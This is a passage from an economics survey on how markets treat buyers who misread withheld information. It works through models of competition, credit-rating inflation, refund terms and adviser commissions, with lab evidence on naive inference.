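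A cap on the low price can still reduce the harm, sometimes without reducing trade. With 70% of buyers naive, the marketplace could cut the low price from 0.6 to 0.43 before sellers of worthless items preferred to charge 1. The cut would reduce a naive buyer's average loss from 0.36 to 0.26 without stopping any sales to sophisticated buyers. A lower cap would protect naive buyers further but prevent some worthwhile trades. The published version, *Optimal Trade Mechanisms with Adverse Selection and Inferential Naïvety* (Murooka and Yamashita, 2025), also covers menus that maximise the seller's profit instead of the total gain. All types of buyer trade under those menus too.

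## Does competition between sellers protect naive buyers?

A single seller can profit from naive buyers because no rival offers them anything better. In *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2023) study when a rival would make a better offer in a market where firms can prove their quality or stay silent.

In their model, every buyer wants one product, which is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Each firm's product is good with probability θ, independently of its rival's, so the average quality is θ. Production costs nothing. Each firm sets one price for all buyers and chooses whether to prove its quality, which it can do for free. It cannot lie or reveal its rival's quality. A share α of buyers are fully cursed, so they value a silent firm's product at θ, whatever it charges.

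### One firm

A monopolist with a good product proves its quality, charges 1 and sells to everyone. With a bad product, it says nothing and charges θ. Sophisticated buyers infer from the silence that the product is bad and don't buy it, but naive buyers pay θ for something worthless. If θ = 0.6, the product is bad 40% of the time, so a naive buyer loses 0.24 on average.

Any policy that corrects naive beliefs therefore helps buyers. If the bad product is worthless, the policy doesn't change the total gain from trade, because paying for the product only moves money from buyer to firm. A policy like this can also create trade if the bad product is worth something. Suppose a bad product is worth 0.2 and is as likely as a good one, so the average product is worth 0.6. A silent firm can sell to naive buyers for 0.6 or to everyone for 0.2. Once α is at most a third, the firm chooses the lower price,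 and sophisticated buyers get the product too.

### Two firms

If both firms have good products, both prove it, and competition drives their prices to zero. If both have bad products, both stay silent. Naive buyers then overrate the two products equally, but any firm that tried to profit from the mistake would be undercut, so the buyers pay nothing for a worthless product. Two firms of equal quality therefore never exploit naive buyers, meaning that they never charge them more than a product is worth.

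With θ = 0.6, the firms' qualities differ 48% of the time. The good firm then proves its quality and the bad one stays silent, so a naive buyer thinks he is choosing between products worth 1 and 0.6. The silent firm can cut its price to zero if it has to. The good firm can therefore be sure of winning him only if it charges no more than 0.4. But it would have to offer the same price to sophisticated buyers, who would pay 1. It has two options:

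- Sell to everyone at 1 − θ, and earn 1 − θ.
- Sell only to sophisticated buyers at 1, and earn 1 − α.

Selling to everyone is at least as profitable for the good firm as selling only to sophisticated buyers when α ≥ θ. If α = 0.7, the firm earns 0.4 by selling to everyone at a price of 0.4, but would earn only 0.3 from sophisticated buyers alone. It therefore sells to everyone, and every buyer gets the good product and gains 0.6.

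If α = 0.3, the good firm can earn 0.7 by charging 1 and selling only to sophisticated buyers, so it will not cut its price to 0.4. The silent firm can then charge naive buyers a positive price. No pair of fixed prices is stable. If the good firm charged 1, the silent firm could charge naive buyers about 0.6. The good firm could win them back by charging slightly less than 1, and the two firms would keep undercutting each other until the good firm's price reached 0.7. Below that price, the good firm would earn more by returning to 1 and giving up the naive buyers.

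In equilibrium, both firms choose their prices at random, the good firm between 0.7 and 1 and the silent one between 0.3 and 0.6. The probabilities that their prices are at most p are

- Good firm: (p − 0.7) / (p − 0.4) for p below 1
- Silent firm: (p − 0.3) / (0.3 × (p + 0.4)).

The first expression approaches 1/2 as p approaches 1, so the good firm charges exactly 1 with probability 1/2. These probabilities make each firm indifferent between the prices in its range. For example, if the silent firm charges 0.3, it wins every naive buyer and earns 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If it charges 0.6, it wins them only when the good firm charges 1, so it earns 0.3 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.09 on average.

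A naive buyer chooses the good product only if its price is less than 0.4 above the silent firm's. This happens about 28% of the time, averaged over both firms' prices. Welfare, the total gain from trade, equals the share of buyers who get the good product, which is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.78, compared with 1 when α was 0.7.

### How naive buyers lower prices for everyone else

The next table applies Ispano and Schwardmann's formulas to the case of unequal qualities, with θ = 0.6. Surplus is the true value of what a buyer gets minus the price.

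| Share of naive buyers α | Average price of the good product | Naive buyers who get it | Surplus: sophisticated / naive | Average surplus of all buyers | Profit: good firm / silent firm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | – | 0 / – | 0 | 1.00 / 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 9% | 0.01 / −0.49 | −0.04 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 28% | 0.09 / −0.24 | −0.01 | 0.70 / 0.09 | 0.78 |
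| 50% | 0.68 | 56% | 0.32 / 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 / 0 | 1.00 |

When no buyers are naive, the silent firm is no competition and the good firm charges 1. Naive buyers might buy from the silent firm, so the good firm has to compete for them. The more naive buyers there are, the more it lowers its price, and sophisticated buyers pay the lower price too. A naive buyer may be hurt by his own mistake, but he helps all other buyers, including other naive ones.

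Welfare falls and then rises as α grows. An extra naive buyer almost certainly buys the bad product when there are few of them. When there are many, an extra one gives the good firm more reason to cut its price, which leads other buyers to choose the good product. With θ = 0.6, welfare is lowest, at about 0.76, when α is a little over 40%.

### How protection can backfire

Governments can try to protect buyers who don't understand silence by teaching them to be suspicious of it, as the EU does with its financial literacy programme, or by making firms disclose, as US law does for nutrition labels. A third party can also publish the information, as the Hospital Compare website does for American hospitals. In the model, each policy gives some naive buyers correct beliefs and so reduces α. But each can miss people, because not everyone absorbs the lesson, a compulsory label can be hard to spot,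 and a website helps only those who know about it.

If any one of these policies reduces α from 70% to 30%, the average price of the good product rises from 0.40 to 0.91. Surplus falls from 0.60 to −0.24 for buyers who are still naive, and to 0.09 for those who learned the truth. Every buyer is worse off, the firms' combined profit nearly doubles, and welfare falls.

Cutting the share of naive buyers, α, from 50% to 10% raises welfare from 0.78 to 0.91 but lowers buyers' average surplus from 0.23 to −0.04. A policy that reaches everybody always restores full welfare, but it lets the good firm charge 1, so buyers get nothing. With θ = 0.6, such a policy benefits buyers as a group only if α starts below about 31%, and naive buyers only if it starts below about 44%. Cutting α from 10% to zero does help buyers, because the naive buyers who remain at 10% lose the most.

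Ispano and Schwardmann conclude that regulators should not intervene merely because many people misread silence. In the table, misreading is most common at α = 70%, where nobody overpays. They suggest testing for exploitation directly, by giving accurate information to a group too small for firms to notice and seeing whether those people buy something else. They also advise caution when an industry supports mandatory disclosure but wants to limit how prominent it is. The silent firm's profit is α(θ − α), which is highest when α is half of θ, so a firm with a bad product would welcome a policy that cut α from 70% to 30%.

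More firms do not necessarily solve the problem. A second good firm would end exploitation, because the two good firms would compete their prices down to zero. But adding a second bad firm could leave naive buyers without the good product. If α = 0.3, the two bad firms, which stay silent, would drive each other's price to zero, and the good firm would charge 1 and sell only to sophisticated buyers. Naive buyers would no longer overpay, but welfare would fall from 0.78 to 0.70.

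### Making buyers less naive without curing them

A warning might make every naive buyer somewhat more sceptical without changing α. A partly cursed buyer, with cursedness χ, puts weight χ on the naive value of a silent firm, θ, and the remaining weight on the correct value, zero, and so values the firm at χθ. The earlier analysis still applies, with χθ in place of θ.

With α still at 0.3 and θ at 0.6, suppose χ falls from 1 to 0.5. Naive buyers then value the silent firm's product at 0.3, which is low enough for the good firm to compete for them. It charges 0.7, and every buyer gets the good product and a surplus of 0.3. If χ falls further, to 0.25, the good firm can raise its price to 0.85 without losing any buyers, which halves each buyer's surplus. Making naive buyers more sceptical never lowers welfare in this model, but beyond a certain point the benefit goes to the good firm. If α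 is at least θ, any reduction in χ only raises the price.

### When firms choose their quality

If firms can invest in quality, exploitation also rewards firms that don't. Suppose a firm can make a good product by paying a fixed cost of 0.04. θ is now the probability that each firm does so, and naive buyers still know θ. A good product earns money only if the rival's is bad, which has probability 1 − θ. Without exploitation, it then sells for 1 − θ, while a bad product earns nothing. Firms are therefore indifferent between investing and not investing when (1 − θ)² = 0.04, so θ = 0.8. This outcome requires α to be at least 80%.

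If education reduced α from 80% to 70% and θ stayed at 0.8, a good product would earn 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 on average, or 0.02 after its cost. A bad one would earn 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056. Firms would therefore invest less often, and θ would be 0.76 in the new equilibrium. Welfare, net of investment costs, would fall from 0.90 to 0.79, mainly because naive buyers would now choose bad products. Complete education would raise θ to 0.96 and welfare to 0.92. Ispano and Schwardmann prove that complete protection always raises welfare when firms choose their quality.

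Partial protection reduces welfare in fewer cases when buyers differ in taste. In another version of the model, buyers are spread along a line between the two firms and like a product less the farther they are from its firm, so some of them should buy the lower-quality product. With θ = 0.6, the formulas for that version imply that slightly reducing α, the share of naive buyers, lowers welfare only if α is nearly 98% or higher. But it still lowers buyers' average surplus whenever α is above about 29%, because the better firm raises its price.

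### When every seller selects

Hoffmann and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about competition. In their model of competing ski resorts, each resort knows the customer's tastes and shows him the better of its two attributes. Naive and sophisticated customers both value a resort more when the attribute it shows is better, so if the resorts are alike and charge the same fixed price, both choose the one that shows the best attribute.

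For example, if components are uniform on (0, 1) and two resorts show 0.9 and 0.6, a naive customer adds 0.5 to each and gets 1.40 and 1.10. The correct values are 1.35 and 0.90, so he overrates both resorts but still picks the right one. He does so for any number of similar resorts and any distribution of components, and therefore benefits from selection as much as a sophisticated customer does. With two resorts, his expected payoff before the price is 1.20 if both select and 1.17 if both show a random component.

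The same argument applies when two similar candidates tailor their messages to each voter. Naive voters overrate both candidates but still vote as sophisticated voters would. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore find that votes reflect voters' preferences better when both candidates target their messages. The benefit to any one voter is small in a large electorate because it depends on the chance of casting the deciding vote.

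If resorts know how much each customer values each offer, they can also charge personal prices. Competition then makes each customer pay the difference between his valuations of the best and second-best offers. In the example, a naive customer pays 1.40 − 1.10 = 0.30 and a sophisticated one pays 1.35 − 0.90 = 0.45. Both get the same holiday, but the naive customer pays less because he overvalues the second-best offer. He does not realise that a resort whose best attribute is only 0.6 must be poor in other respects too.

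The next table extends the uniform example to show a customer's average surplus with personal prices. It assumes that he always chooses one of the resorts.

| Number of resorts | Random components, either kind of customer | Selection, sophisticated customer | Selection, naive customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.38 |

With two resorts, selection hurts sophisticated customers. It helps them find the better offer, but it also makes the offers look more different, and the winning resort charges for the difference. With more resorts, the second-best offer is usually close to the best, and customers keep most of the benefit.

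### When consent rules help

If prices are fixed and customers are sophisticated, a ban on collecting data about their tastes takes away useful information. Requiring sellers to ask for consent can also hurt these customers because, as with a single resort, it lets sellers credibly promise not to select.

Whether a resort wants to make that promise now depends on its rivals instead of the outside option. Good rivals make it prefer to select openly, just as a good outside option did. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that with enough similar firms, all of them choose to collect the data openly, so a consent rule does no harm. In the uniform case, two firms are enough.

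A consent rule can do harm when a strong firm faces a weak one. Suppose a strong resort's rival has components worth at most 0.5, has no data, and shows one component at random. Sophisticated customers choose the strong resort 88% of the time if it selects which component to show them, and 94% of the time if it promises not to. The resort therefore prefers to promise, and these customers' average payoff falls from 1.023 to 1.005. If all customers are naive, the resort has no reason to make the promise.

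With personal prices, competing firms always want to select, just as a single seller does, so a consent rule no longer hurts buyers by making a promise credible. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that consent laws benefit buyers when competition is weak or lopsided, buyers are naive and firms can charge personal prices. The clearest example is the single seller that overcharges naive customers. There is a milder example in the first row of the table, where sophisticated customers of two similar resorts would gain 0.03 by refusing consent. Naive customers of those resorts would lose 0.10 under a ban.

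Consent may also be a weak safeguard for the people who need it most. A customer who doesn't realise that a firm will use his data to choose what he sees has little reason to refuse. In that case, only a ban would protect him from a single seller.

### Why the two models differ

In both models, competition protects naive buyers when they overrate all offers equally. This happens when two firms with bad products both stay silent, and when two resorts each hide their worse attribute. In the harmful case that Ispano and Schwardmann describe, one firm has disclosed everything about its product, so naive buyers overrate only its rival. A resort can never disclose everything, because it has room to show only one of its two attributes.

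Customers choosing between resorts can also make one-sided mistakes. If two resorts charge the same fixed price and differ only in that one has data on its customers, naive customers choose the resort with data 67% of the time, compared with 52% for sophisticated customers. The average payoff is 1.17 for naive customers and 1.19 for sophisticated ones.

The silent firm's ability to exploit naive buyers also depends on the good firm having to charge everyone the same price. If the good firm could set personal prices, it would charge naive buyers 0.4 and sophisticated ones 1, and every naive buyer would get the good product, whatever the value of α. Neither paper analyses this case, so this is an inference from the two models. It suggests that personal prices can protect naive buyers when a rival with a better product competes for them, even though such prices let a single seller take the most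 from them.

In both models, the better seller has a reason to favour consumer education. Naive buyers underestimate the difference between the best offer and the next best, which limits what the better seller can charge. When firms differ in quality and θ = 0.6, educating everyone raises the good firm's price from 0.4 to 1 if α was at least 0.6. With two resorts that select and charge personal prices, education raises the average price from 0.27 to 0.40.

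### Does competition make buyers more sceptical?

These models take α as given, but competition might change how people reason. Seeing one firm prove its quality could make a rival's silence look more suspicious. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested this with 173 people. Each sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, and a receiver tried to guess it. In one version, two senders competed, and the one the receiver preferred had a 75% chance of being the one paid.

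Competition led senders to reveal more. They disclosed the number 2 in 41% of cases instead of 25%, and the number 3 in 85% instead of 71%. Receivers earned more as a result. But their guesses about hidden numbers did not change significantly, even though the average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62.

Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that competition can make buyers more naive. In their experiment, sellers disclosed more when they had rivals, but buyers became less sceptical, which cancelled the benefit. Describing a situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. The researchers compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. A firm could exploit this reaction by making its market look more competitive than it is.

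## What happens to fees and contract terms when buyers trust paid ratings and sales advice?

A seller who chooses which facts to show has an interest in the sale. Credit rating agencies don't own the bonds they rate and mortgage brokers don't lend the money, so their bias depends on who pays them and for what. Firms settle both by contract. A naive receiver therefore misjudges a contract he may never see, and the firms can write it to profit from his trust. Bad advice can still lead to a fine, a refund or a lost reputation for the firms.

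### Ratings that the issuer pays for

A company that issues a bond typically pays an agency for its credit rating, and only if the agency publishes it. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) study this arrangement when a share α of investors are trusting and the rest are sophisticated. Trusting investors believe any published rating and infer nothing from a missing one.

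The agency first sets its fee. It then receives a signal about the bond and proposes a rating. The signal is correct with probability e. The issuer can buy and publish the rating or decline it. Since no issuer pays for a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one.

Suppose the agency gives a good rating to a bond that it thinks is bad. If the bond defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, so it loses its future profits, ρ. The bond is actually bad with probability e, and a bad bond defaults with probability d, so the expected cost of the lie is e·d·ρ. The agency inflates its ratings if the fee is higher than this cost.

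The issuer will pay no more than the rating adds to its revenue. If the agency calls every bond good, sophisticated investors learn nothing, so only trusting investors will pay extra. In the model, they buy two units of a highly rated bond, at a margin of V_G each, while every investor would buy one unit of an unrated bond at a margin of V₀. The agency therefore inflates its ratings when

2αV_G − V₀ > e·d·ρ.

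A simplified example, in which each investor buys at most one bond, shows who pays for this. Half of all bonds are bad, and half of the bad ones default. A bond costs the issuer 80 to supply and pays 100, or nothing if it defaults. An average bond is worth 75, so nobody will pay enough for an unrated one to cover the issuer's cost. The agency's signal is right 90% of the time. A bond with a good signal is worth 95, which is 15 more than it costs to supply.

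If the agency inflates its ratings, the issuer can sell to trusting investors at 95, so it will pay a fee of up to 15α per potential investor. With ρ = 20, the expected cost of a lie is 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9, and the agency inflates its ratings if α exceeds 60%. At α = 80%, it collects 12 on every bond and loses an average of 4.5 in expected future profits, which leaves 7.5. Honest ratings would earn it 9 on half the bonds, or 4.5 on average.

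Each trusting investor then pays 95 for a bond worth 75. Of the 20 he loses, 15 goes to the agency and 5 is wasted because the average bond costs more to supply than it is worth. Sophisticated investors buy nothing, so they lose only the chance to buy good bonds.

Bolton and colleagues expect ratings to be more inflated in booms, when defaults are rarer and more investors are trusting. They cite a study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery that found ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. They also argue that issuers split such securities into tranches, or layers of risk, to sell highly rated pieces to trusting investors. In their model, the splitting only reduces efficiency.

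### Why a second agency can make matters worse

A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. In a two-agency version of the example, the agencies receive independent signals, report them honestly, and charge fees low enough for issuers to buy every good rating they can get.

- Both signals are good 41% of the time. The bond is then worth 99.4, and everyone buys it.
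- Both are bad 41% of the time, and nobody buys.
- The signals conflict 18% of the time. The bond is worth only 75, but the issuer publishes the good rating and rejects the bad one. Trusting investors see one good rating and pay 95.

With one honest agency, the total gain from trade is 7.5 per potential investor. With two, it is 7.95 − 0.9α, where α is the share of investors who are trusting, so the second agency reduces the total gain if α is above 50%. The second signal makes good ratings more reliable, but trusting investors also buy some bonds that are not worth supplying. Even though both agencies are honest, ratings shopping costs a trusting investor 3.6 on average.

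Competition also changes the incentive to lie. A second good rating raises a bond's value to a trusting investor by only 4.4, so each of two agencies can charge at most 4.4α for an inflated rating, whereas a single agency could charge 15α. But each also has less future business to lose. In the example, two agencies are more tempted to lie than one if sharing the market leaves each with less than about 29% of the future business a single agency would have at stake.

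Bolton and colleagues find that one agency is more efficient than two in a broad range of cases, and in every case in a two-period version where future profits arise within the model. The main result relies on an assumed lower limit on α, which ensures that some shopping always occurs. They cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

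Bolton and colleagues propose a two-part remedy because inflation and shopping have different causes. The first part is upfront fees, which issuers pay whatever the rating. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed to this arrangement with the three main agencies in 2008. In the model, it removes the reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still hide a bad one. The second part therefore requires agencies to publish every rating that an issuer requests. In the example, trusting investors would then refuse to buy when they saw conflicting ratings, and the total gain would be 7.95 for any α. Upfront fees may give agencies less reason to make their ratings accurate, so Bolton and colleagues also suggest oversight of the agencies' methods.

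### Complex assets give issuers more to choose from

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, but rating inflation became a serious problem only in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Rating-Shopping*, propose that the growing complexity of assets triggered it. In their model, agencies report honestly but disagree more about complex assets, so issuers have more to gain from seeking a second opinion.

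For example, suppose each rating is equally likely to overstate or understate an asset's value by a fixed amount, and a second rating costs the issuer 2. After a low first rating, the second has an even chance of being higher. If the error is 1, a second rating gains the issuer only 1 on average, so it doesn't buy one, and ratings are right on average. If the error is 6, the average gain is 6, so an issuer with a low first rating buys a second and publishes it if it is higher. Three-quarters of published ratings are then 6 too high and a quarter are 6 too low, so investors who take them at face value overpay by 3 on average.

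This bias arises only when agencies make different errors and issuers can shop for ratings. Shopping also gives issuers a reason to make their assets more complex. Skreta and Veldkamp add that investors did not notice the increase in complexity, and that asset prices would not have risen if they had.

Because the agencies in this account are honest, paying them upfront would not remove the bias, but publishing all the ratings would if investors averaged them. Ratings became less accurate during the housing boom, which fits both explanations, since assets were becoming more complex and investors had less reason to check them.

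### Why credulous customers get smaller refunds

A salesperson's advice can be too optimistic even if no outside party pays for it. The sender's bias was fixed in the cheap-talk models, but in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2013), the seller chooses its own bias by setting a price and a refund before meeting the customer. The seller then receives a private signal about how well the product suits the customer and recommends for or against buying. A customer who buys learns the product's true value and can then keep it or cancel for the refund.

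Suppose the value of a service is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The seller pays 25 to set it up and another 30 to continue it, so customers should cancel when the value is below 30. A refund of 30 would lead them to do so. The seller has a forecast of the value, also between 0 and 100, which is right half the time and pure noise otherwise. This forecast simplifies the signal in the model.

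With a refund of 30, the seller earns the same whether or not the customer cancels, so it would recommend the service to everyone at any profitable price. Rational customers would therefore ignore its advice. They would not buy without advice, because selling to everyone loses 0.5 per customer even if they cancel efficiently.

The seller can make its advice credible by offering a larger refund. With a refund of 48 and a price of 67.8, it earns 12.8 if the customer stays but loses 5.2 if he cancels. If the forecast is below 48, he would cancel 74% of the time and the seller would lose money on average, so it advises him not to buy. This contract is roughly the most profitable, although it leads some customers to cancel a service that is worth more to them than it costs to continue. The seller accepts this because the larger refund makes its advice believable.

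Credulous customers believe any forecast, so the seller gives them all a forecast of 100. They expect never to cancel if the forecast is right, so they value a refund less than it costs the seller. The seller therefore offers a refund of 20, less than the 30 it saves when a customer cancels.

| | Rational customers | Credulous, no legal minimum | Credulous, minimum refund of 30 | Credulous, minimum refund of 48 |
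|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 67.8 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| Refund | 48 | 20 | 30 | 48 |
| Share the seller advises to buy | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Seller's profit per customer | 4.4 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| Customer's true gain | 0 | −24.0 | −22.8 | −19.2 |
| Total gain | 4.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.1 |

A legal minimum of 30 slightly reduces the credulous customers' loss and prevents some waste. A minimum of 48 protects them more but leads them to cancel too often. Neither minimum stops the seller from recommending the service to everyone.

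A minimum refund can do much more when some customers are rational and others are credulous. In the working paper of *Sales Talk*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) consider a seller who must offer both groups the same contract. A contract that attracts rational customers also protects credulous ones, who pay the lower price and get honest advice. In their example, the seller prefers to sell only to credulous customers, and exploit them, if they make up more than 19% of all customers. A minimum refund of 48 raises this threshold to about 26%. If 22% of customers are credulous, the rule therefore makes the seller serve everyone, and the credulous customers' average loss disappears. The rule can help even where it looks unnecessary, because the seller was already willing to offer this refund to rational customers.

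The safest minimum refund is the cost that the seller saves when a customer cancels, which is 30 here. Inderst and Ottaviani prove that a minimum no higher than this never reduces efficiency, whatever the mix of customers. If all customers are rational, however, forcing the seller to change the refund it chose only reduces the total gain.

By contrast, competition helps when customers are rational, because it lowers the margin on each sale and so leaves the seller with less reason to give bad advice and less need to offer an excessive refund. It does not correct credulous customers' mistaken belief that they won't cancel. In the 2009 analysis, strong enough competition can even push the price so low that the seller profits only from customers who cancel, and so recommends the product to those it expects to cancel.

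Existing rules often target sales where buyers seem likely to believe sellers too readily. The US Federal Trade Commission gives buyers three days to cancel many purchases of $25 or more made away from the seller's premises. A New York bill extended the cancellation period for some insurance contracts from 30 to 90 days for people aged 65 or over. Inderst and Ottaviani know of no systematic empirical study of such rules.

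### Free advice and hidden commissions

Financial advisers could charge customers directly, but product providers often pay them a commission instead. *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) explains when each arrangement arises. In the model, a customer chooses between a basic product, sold at cost, and a special product from a single provider. The adviser can judge better than the customer which one suits the customer's circumstances. Wary customers understand that commissions influence advice, while naive ones believe that the adviser always recommends the product more likely to suit them.

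Let q be the adviser's estimate of the probability that the special product is the better match. The adviser receives a commission t if the customer buys it and loses L if he ends up with the wrong product, for example through a fine. Recommending the special product pays t − (1 − q)L, and recommending the basic one pays −qL. The adviser therefore recommends the special product when

q ≥ 1/2 − t/(2L).

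Without a commission, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. A commission lowers the threshold below one-half.

The customer sees the price but not the commission. The provider and adviser maximise their joint profit by setting the commission equal to the provider's whole profit margin, and they divide the proceeds through a separate fixed payment. A wary customer can therefore infer the commission from the price. To convince her that the advice is honest, the provider sells the special product at cost, which leaves no margin for a commission. The adviser charges her a fee and passes the money on to the provider.

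A naive customer doesn't make this inference. Suppose, for example, that the right product is worth 120 more than the wrong one, L is 100, production costs are zero, and q has density 2(1 − q), so the special product suits a third of customers.

| | Wary customer | Naive customer |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for advice | 10 | 0 |
| Price of the special product | 0 | 40 |
| Commission | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest q at which the adviser recommends it | 50% | 30% |
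| Probability of buying it | 25% | 49% |
| Average payment | 10 | 19.6 |
| True benefit of the advice | 10 | 3.9 |
| Customer's net gain | 0 | −15.7 |

The naive customer expects to buy the special product 25% of the time, so a price of 40 seems to cost him 10 on average, the same as the wary customer's fee. He actually buys it 49% of the time, and so pays 19.6 on average. Because the customer underestimates how often he will pay the price, the provider and adviser gain by charging him entirely through the price instead of a fee. The extra bad matches cost the adviser 5.1 on average, which is less than the extra 9.6 in payments.

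If the provider can offer only one contract, it chooses the honest one when α is low enough, so the presence of wary customers protects naive ones. When α is high, it serves only naive customers and exploits them. If it can offer both contracts, each group chooses the contract meant for it, and naive customers lose that protection.

In this version of the model, banning commissions would restore honest advice, and so would disclosing them if disclosure made naive customers wary. The case for a ban is weaker when the adviser must work to learn about the customer. An adviser who expects to recommend the basic product anyway has little reason to check whether the customer is one of the few people a special product suits. A moderate commission makes the choice less obvious, so checking becomes more worthwhile. In the example, the incentive to check would be strongest at a commission of 33, which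 makes the adviser indifferent between the products beforehand. The best commission balances the adviser's extra effort against the bias the commission creates, and a ban could leave even wary customers with worse advice.

Free advice does not prove that customers are naive. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a European survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of financial products, in which only around 5% of those who used an adviser or broker had paid a direct fee. More than half thought that advisers or the provider's own staff gave completely independent advice. That belief supports Inderst and Ottaviani's account of naivety, but the rarity of direct fees has another possible explanation. If advisers cannot make upfront payments to providers, a provider can profit only through the product's price. The model then predicts free advice and positive commissions even for wary customers, although naive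 customers still face higher prices and more biased advice.

Competition helps naive customers here by lowering the price of the special product, which leaves less money for commissions and so reduces the bias in the advice. But it gives firms little reason to educate customers, because even competing firms earn more when customers are naive. A firm that exposed its rivals' commissions might win customers for a while, but it would give up the larger profits that all firms make when customers trust free advice.

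## Do people correct for selection in practice?

In a laboratory game, researchers can compare what the sender hid with what receivers thought she was hiding. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, did this with 324 people who played a disclosure game for 45 rounds and changed partners at random. A computer picked a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it or say nothing but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half. He earned more when his guess was accurate, and the sender earned more when his guess was high. If everyone reasons correctly, senders report every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 after silence.

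Some people kept the same role throughout, while others switched between sender and receiver. One group also learned the true number after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
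| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high after silence. A sender with a 2 therefore gained by hiding it, and more than half did. Senders seemed to know this. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what receivers guessed after silence, those with fixed roles said 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. Receivers in the same sessions were less accurate about senders, estimating that 27% of those with a 2 had reported it when 42% had. People from the same pool were thus better at predicting how others would react to silence than at working out what silence meant.

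Receivers could also guess high after silence because they are confused about the game or want to be kind to the sender. Jin and colleagues measured both using guesses about numbers that senders had reported, where naivety can play no part. They estimated that 5% to 11% of those guesses were random and 3% to 4% reflected generosity. Both were too rare to explain the guesses after silence, and their model fitted much better once they added naive beliefs.

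Higher stakes made little difference. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers still lost about 9% of what the best guess would have earned them, compared with about 10% before. Another 84 people played without feedback, using numbers from 1 to 10. When the sender stayed silent, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, but the hidden numbers averaged 2.62.

### What makes receivers more sceptical?

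Direct feedback had the largest effect. Receivers who learned the true number after each round guessed 2.19 on average after silence in the first 15 rounds, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.90. In the last 15 rounds they guessed 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. Among people with fixed roles and no feedback, the gap between the average guess and the true average went from 0.51 in the first 15 rounds to 0.59 in the last 15.

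After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed everyone in the changing-role sessions how often senders had reported and hidden each number. Receivers could have used these statistics to calculate the average hidden number and see that they were guessing too high, but their guesses did not fall in the next five rounds. They seem to have learned from their own wrong guesses instead.

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tried two other remedies with 303 people in Nottingham. Each sender faced two receivers, and nobody got feedback during the 30 rounds. In one version, the two receivers could chat for a minute before guessing. In another, the number was a restaurant's hygiene rating, and the instructions showed a card like those in British restaurant windows.

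| | Plain version | With chat | Restaurant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 2 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| Average hidden number | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

Neither change significantly affected the guesses. Talking may not have helped because pairs rarely discussed why a sender might hide a number. Only 70 of the 2,302 chat messages gave a reason, and 44% of the pairs never gave one. Pairs who sent more of these messages did guess lower, although they may already have been better reasoners. Senders wrongly expected the restaurant setting to make customers suspicious and predicted an average guess of 1.89.

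Nor did competition make receivers more sceptical in the experiments by Sheth and by Penczynski and colleagues.

Montero and Sheth's senders also made mistakes. More than 30% of those with a 3 hid it, even though receivers guessed only about 2.2 after silence. This made receivers look better at correcting for selection than they were. If senders had hidden only 1s and 2s, the hidden numbers would have averaged about 1.5, and the same guesses would have been about 0.7 too high instead of 0.3.

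### Vague, complicated and selected evidence

Deversi and colleagues tested vague and precise language with 158 people in Munich, who played 15 rounds and learned the truth after each. The researchers recorded each guess by its position in the range that the message left open, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Under vague language, a sophisticated receiver should guess 0 and a naive one 0.5. Guesses clustered at those two points, and the average guess was 0.25, above the average true position of 0.13.

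Receivers counted as naive if they chose the exact midpoint in at least 15% of the rounds in which they had something to infer. By this rather generous standard, 43% were naive.

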